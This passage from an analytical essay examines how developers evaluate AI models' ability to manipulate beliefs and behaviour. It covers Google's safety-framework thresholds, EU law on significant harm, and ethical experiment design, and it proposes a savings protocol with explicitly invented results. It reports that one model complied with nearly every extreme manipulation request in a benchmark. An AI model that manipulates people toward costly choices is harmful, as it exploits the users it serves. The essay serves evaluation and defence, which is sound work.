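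The petition measure also depends on the belief measure. Participants saw only the petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it favoured the side the model had promoted. When an AI flips more opinions, more people therefore see the petition that counts. If everyone who started on the promoted side stayed there, this extra exposure alone would explain about 4 of the 7 points by which the AI with tactics raised signing. The design would also miss anyone who would have signed that petition under pressure without changing their mind, because they never saw it.

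In finance, a higher rate of investment isn't clearly harmful. Participants in the UK could keep an extra £1 or invest it, in which case it would supposedly become £2, stay at £1 or fall to 50p. If those results were equally likely, investing would return £1.17 on average, so the AI may have talked people into a good bet. To measure outcome harm, the experiment would have needed to include an option that the researchers knew was worse.

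The results also did not carry over between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or US, 22 showed a significant difference. Indian participants were more likely to make commitments on policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs.

### What result would make a developer act

Google uses these experiments to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and can reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The definition doesn't specify how large a substantial change is, so an odds ratio of 4.76 alone doesn't show whether a model has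 reached the level.

Google also sets an alert threshold below the critical level as an early warning. When a model reaches the threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves safeguards, but if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold instead. Google will release a model at the critical level only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. That review can consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections.

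Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI baseline, showed "no significant uplift" over earlier models, and did not reach the alert threshold. The same model complied with nearly every extreme request in APE. These results are compatible because Google's threshold concerns what a model can achieve, while APE counts what it will attempt. King notes that Google tests safeguards on topics such as terrorism separately. However, a high attempt rate doesn't by itself trigger anything under this framework.

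In their 2026 update, Kowal and colleagues criticise the efficacy result. The odds that Gemini 3 Pro would flip a belief were more than double those for its predecessor, but the margin of error was so wide that the difference wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the model was most likely more persuasive. An increase is the best guess from those data, but it is very uncertain, and a company that tests several outcomes should expect one of them to rise sharply by chance.

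A better rule would require the confidence interval to exclude any increase larger than a limit the developer set beforehand, so that a small, noisy experiment could not count as reassurance. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Suppose the developer set the limit at 1.5 times the previous model's odds of persuasion. An odds ratio of 2.1 with an interval from 0.8 to 5.5 is not a significant increase, but it would fail this test because the interval extends above 1.5. The developer would then have to recruit more people or treat the model as more persuasive.

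Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual rise. If five models in a row each raised the odds by 20%, each increase might be too small to detect, but together they would multiply the odds by about 2.5. Google's comparison with a non-AI baseline guards against this, as long as Google keeps the baseline the same.

Other developers' tests are harder to compare with Google's. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Besides OpenAI's two simulations, Kowal and colleagues describe two tests in which people judged how persuasive written arguments were, one from OpenAI based on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum and one from Anthropic. None of these four OpenAI and Anthropic tests measures whether a real person takes a costly action, so a threshold based on any of them would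 fall earlier in the chain from message to harm than Google's.

### Significant harm in EU law

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where these cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Neither the ban nor the code's definition would usually cover an attempt that fails, or one that changes an opinion without consequences.

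Significant harm and Google's "harm at severe scale" are different standards. A chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of £50,000 has done significant harm to one person, but not harm at severe scale. One that leads ten million people to waste £2 each has cost the public £20 million, but probably hasn't significantly harmed any of them. A company could meet one standard and fail the other, so an evaluation has to report both how many people were affected and how badly.

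Experiments can be relevant evidence because the Act covers likely harm as well as harm that has already happened. They would have to show that a technique works and that the action it produces tends to hurt people. The finance results are some evidence that a technique works but little evidence of harm, since the bet may have been a good one.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation more broadly than the law does. They want to detect problems before release, when a model's behaviour is easier to observe than its consequences, and they point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. Both are good reasons to measure more than the law requires, but the broader definition means that a positive result in the study is not evidence of a legal breach.

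### Measuring harm without causing it

Researchers can't simply test for significant harm, because they would have to inflict it. Akbulut and colleagues make this point, citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 American statement of research ethics. Secrecy can make an experiment unacceptable even when its topics aren't dangerous. Kowal and colleagues mention the serious ethical objections to an undisclosed persuasion study on ChangeMyView, whose members had not agreed to take part.

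One substitute is to give people a small sum, have them choose between options that include one the researchers know is worse, and then refund any loss. The hidden-incentive experiment by Sabour and colleagues had options of known quality but no real stakes, while the finance experiment had real stakes but no option that was clearly worse. An experiment with both features would measure a real loss too small to hurt anyone.

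Researchers can also randomly assign protection against manipulation, instead of the manipulation itself. Scammers will contact a bank's customers whatever the researchers do, so the bank could offer a new safeguard to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups' losses. This measures how much harm the safeguard prevents, not how much harm AI adds, and it needs very large samples. But it can measure larger losses than a laboratory study could ethically risk.

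Laboratory experiments can also test ways to protect people from manipulation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) taught people how language models work by having them play the part of one in training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 42% lower than a control group's. If the AI persuaded half of the control group, for example, it would persuade about 37% of the trained group. Trained participants seemed to respond differently to ethical requests and potentially malicious ones, which is encouraging because training people to refuse everything would also stop them from giving to a good cause. They also rated the AI as slightly more persuasive than untrained people did, although it persuaded fewer of them.

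King writes that Google is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. A refund can't reverse a change in belief. A debriefing may correct false information, but researchers would have to check some weeks later whether the correction had lasted.

### A protocol for one scenario

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model could steer savers into a bad product. Researchers give each participant £5 in an account with no fees. Participants can move the money to another account that charges a £1 fee and offers nothing in return. After a month, the researchers pay out the balance, explain the experiment and refund any fee.

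The developer should choose a primary measure that fits the question and publish it in advance. The best measure of whether the model *can* steer people is the share of everyone assigned to a group who move their money to the costly account, counting anyone who abandons the conversation as not having moved it. If the question is how often the model manipulates people without being told to, the measure would instead be the rate of manipulative tactics in its ordinary conversations.

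The developer randomly assigns people to six groups. In two of them, the model promotes the costly account, and one of these groups first sees a warning that an adviser may have hidden aims. Two more groups talk to the same model when it is giving fair advice, again with and without the warning. The fifth reads a web page that favours the costly account. The sixth talks to a human who earns a bonus for promoting it. Here are some invented results:

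| Group | Assigned | Finished | Said they preferred the costly account | Moved money | Money still there after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair AI | 500 | 450 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Fair AI, with warning | 500 | 450 | 50 | 45 | 35 |
| One-sided page | 500 | 470 | 110 | 90 | 70 |
| Human promoter | 500 | 420 | 130 | 100 | 75 |
| AI promoter | 500 | 440 | 190 | 150 | 105 |
| AI promoter, with warning | 500 | 430 | 150 | 100 | 55 |

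The AI promoter got 30% of people to move their money, compared with 10% for fair advice. This difference of 20 points, with a margin of error of about 5, measures the model's total influence. The AI also beat the one-sided page by 12 points, which measures what the conversation adds to slanted text. Its 10-point lead over the human helps show whether the AI is more dangerous than the people who already do this work.

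Publishing every column prevents a misleading choice of denominator. The 150 people who moved their money are 30% of those assigned, 34% of those who finished and 79% of those who said they preferred the costly account.

Compared with fair advice under the same conditions, the AI promoter had an effect of 20 points without the warning and 11 with it. The warning didn't seem to make people reject good advice, since slightly fewer people in the fair-advice group chose the costly account when they saw the warning. A month later, the effect was 13 points without the warning and 4 with it. The model therefore looks less dangerous at follow-up than it did immediately, and the warning looks more useful because it removed a larger share of the effect.

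Recruiting the human promoters is hard because two people have to be online at the same time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who couldn't find a human partner within three minutes went to the AI group instead and made up 47% of it. This weakens the randomisation, because people who log on at quiet times may differ from others. The developer could avoid this by waiting until two people are available before randomly assigning them to talk to each other or to an AI. In the same study, every partner was called "an advisor" so that people's feelings about AI didn't affect the comparison, and the savings experiment could do the same.

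The last step is to state how the result connects to harm, and which numbers are assumptions. Suppose a dishonest company put the model in an app with a million users, 5% of whom ask about savings accounts in a year, and suppose the real fee is £200. Applying the 13-point effect gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.13 \times £200 = £1.3 \text{ million}$$

Only the 0.13 comes from the experiment. People would probably be more careful with their savings than with £5. If that cut the effect to a fifth, the loss would be £260,000. Publishing both figures shows readers which assumption matters, and a later study with larger stakes could replace that assumption with a measurement.

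### Cost, ethics and comparability

This protocol needs 3,000 participants and 500 human promoters. Paying each person £3 for their time, plus £5 to invest or as a bonus, would cost £28,000 before staff costs. A leading developer can easily afford this, but the month-long wait for follow-up results is a bigger problem for a company that releases models frequently. The company could run APE or a similar test on every version and keep the full experiment for models that make more attempts or are much more capable. It could also publish the immediate results before release and the follow-up afterwards, as long as it says in advance which follow-up results would lead it to add safeguards.

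Refunding the fee doesn't remove every ethical objection, because participants still spend a month with a false belief about their money, and some may feel foolish when they learn the truth. Asking them to consent to possible deception is fairer, but it acts as a mild warning and probably reduces the effect. That seems acceptable if every group gets the same consent form, because comparisons between groups remain fair even if the absolute rates are too low.

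Better measurement could also help manipulators. Moore and colleagues warn that people could use detailed records of how beliefs change, and realistic simulated targets, to make persuasion more effective. Google has released the materials for its experiments so that others can repeat them. Developers could likewise share the scenarios, control texts and analysis that other researchers need to check a result, while withholding the prompts that worked best, because those would help scammers most.

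The hardest objection is that nobody will be able to compare models if every developer chooses its own scenario and primary measure. A shared scenario with fixed control materials would help. So would including an older model in each new experiment, because two models tested on the same people at the same time are much easier to compare than two published odds ratios. Developers would still need to repeat the scenario in several countries, because Indian participants responded so differently. Outside the shared scenario, developers can publish the number of people at each step, as Akbulut and colleagues did for their outcomes, so that other researchers can calculate the rates they need.
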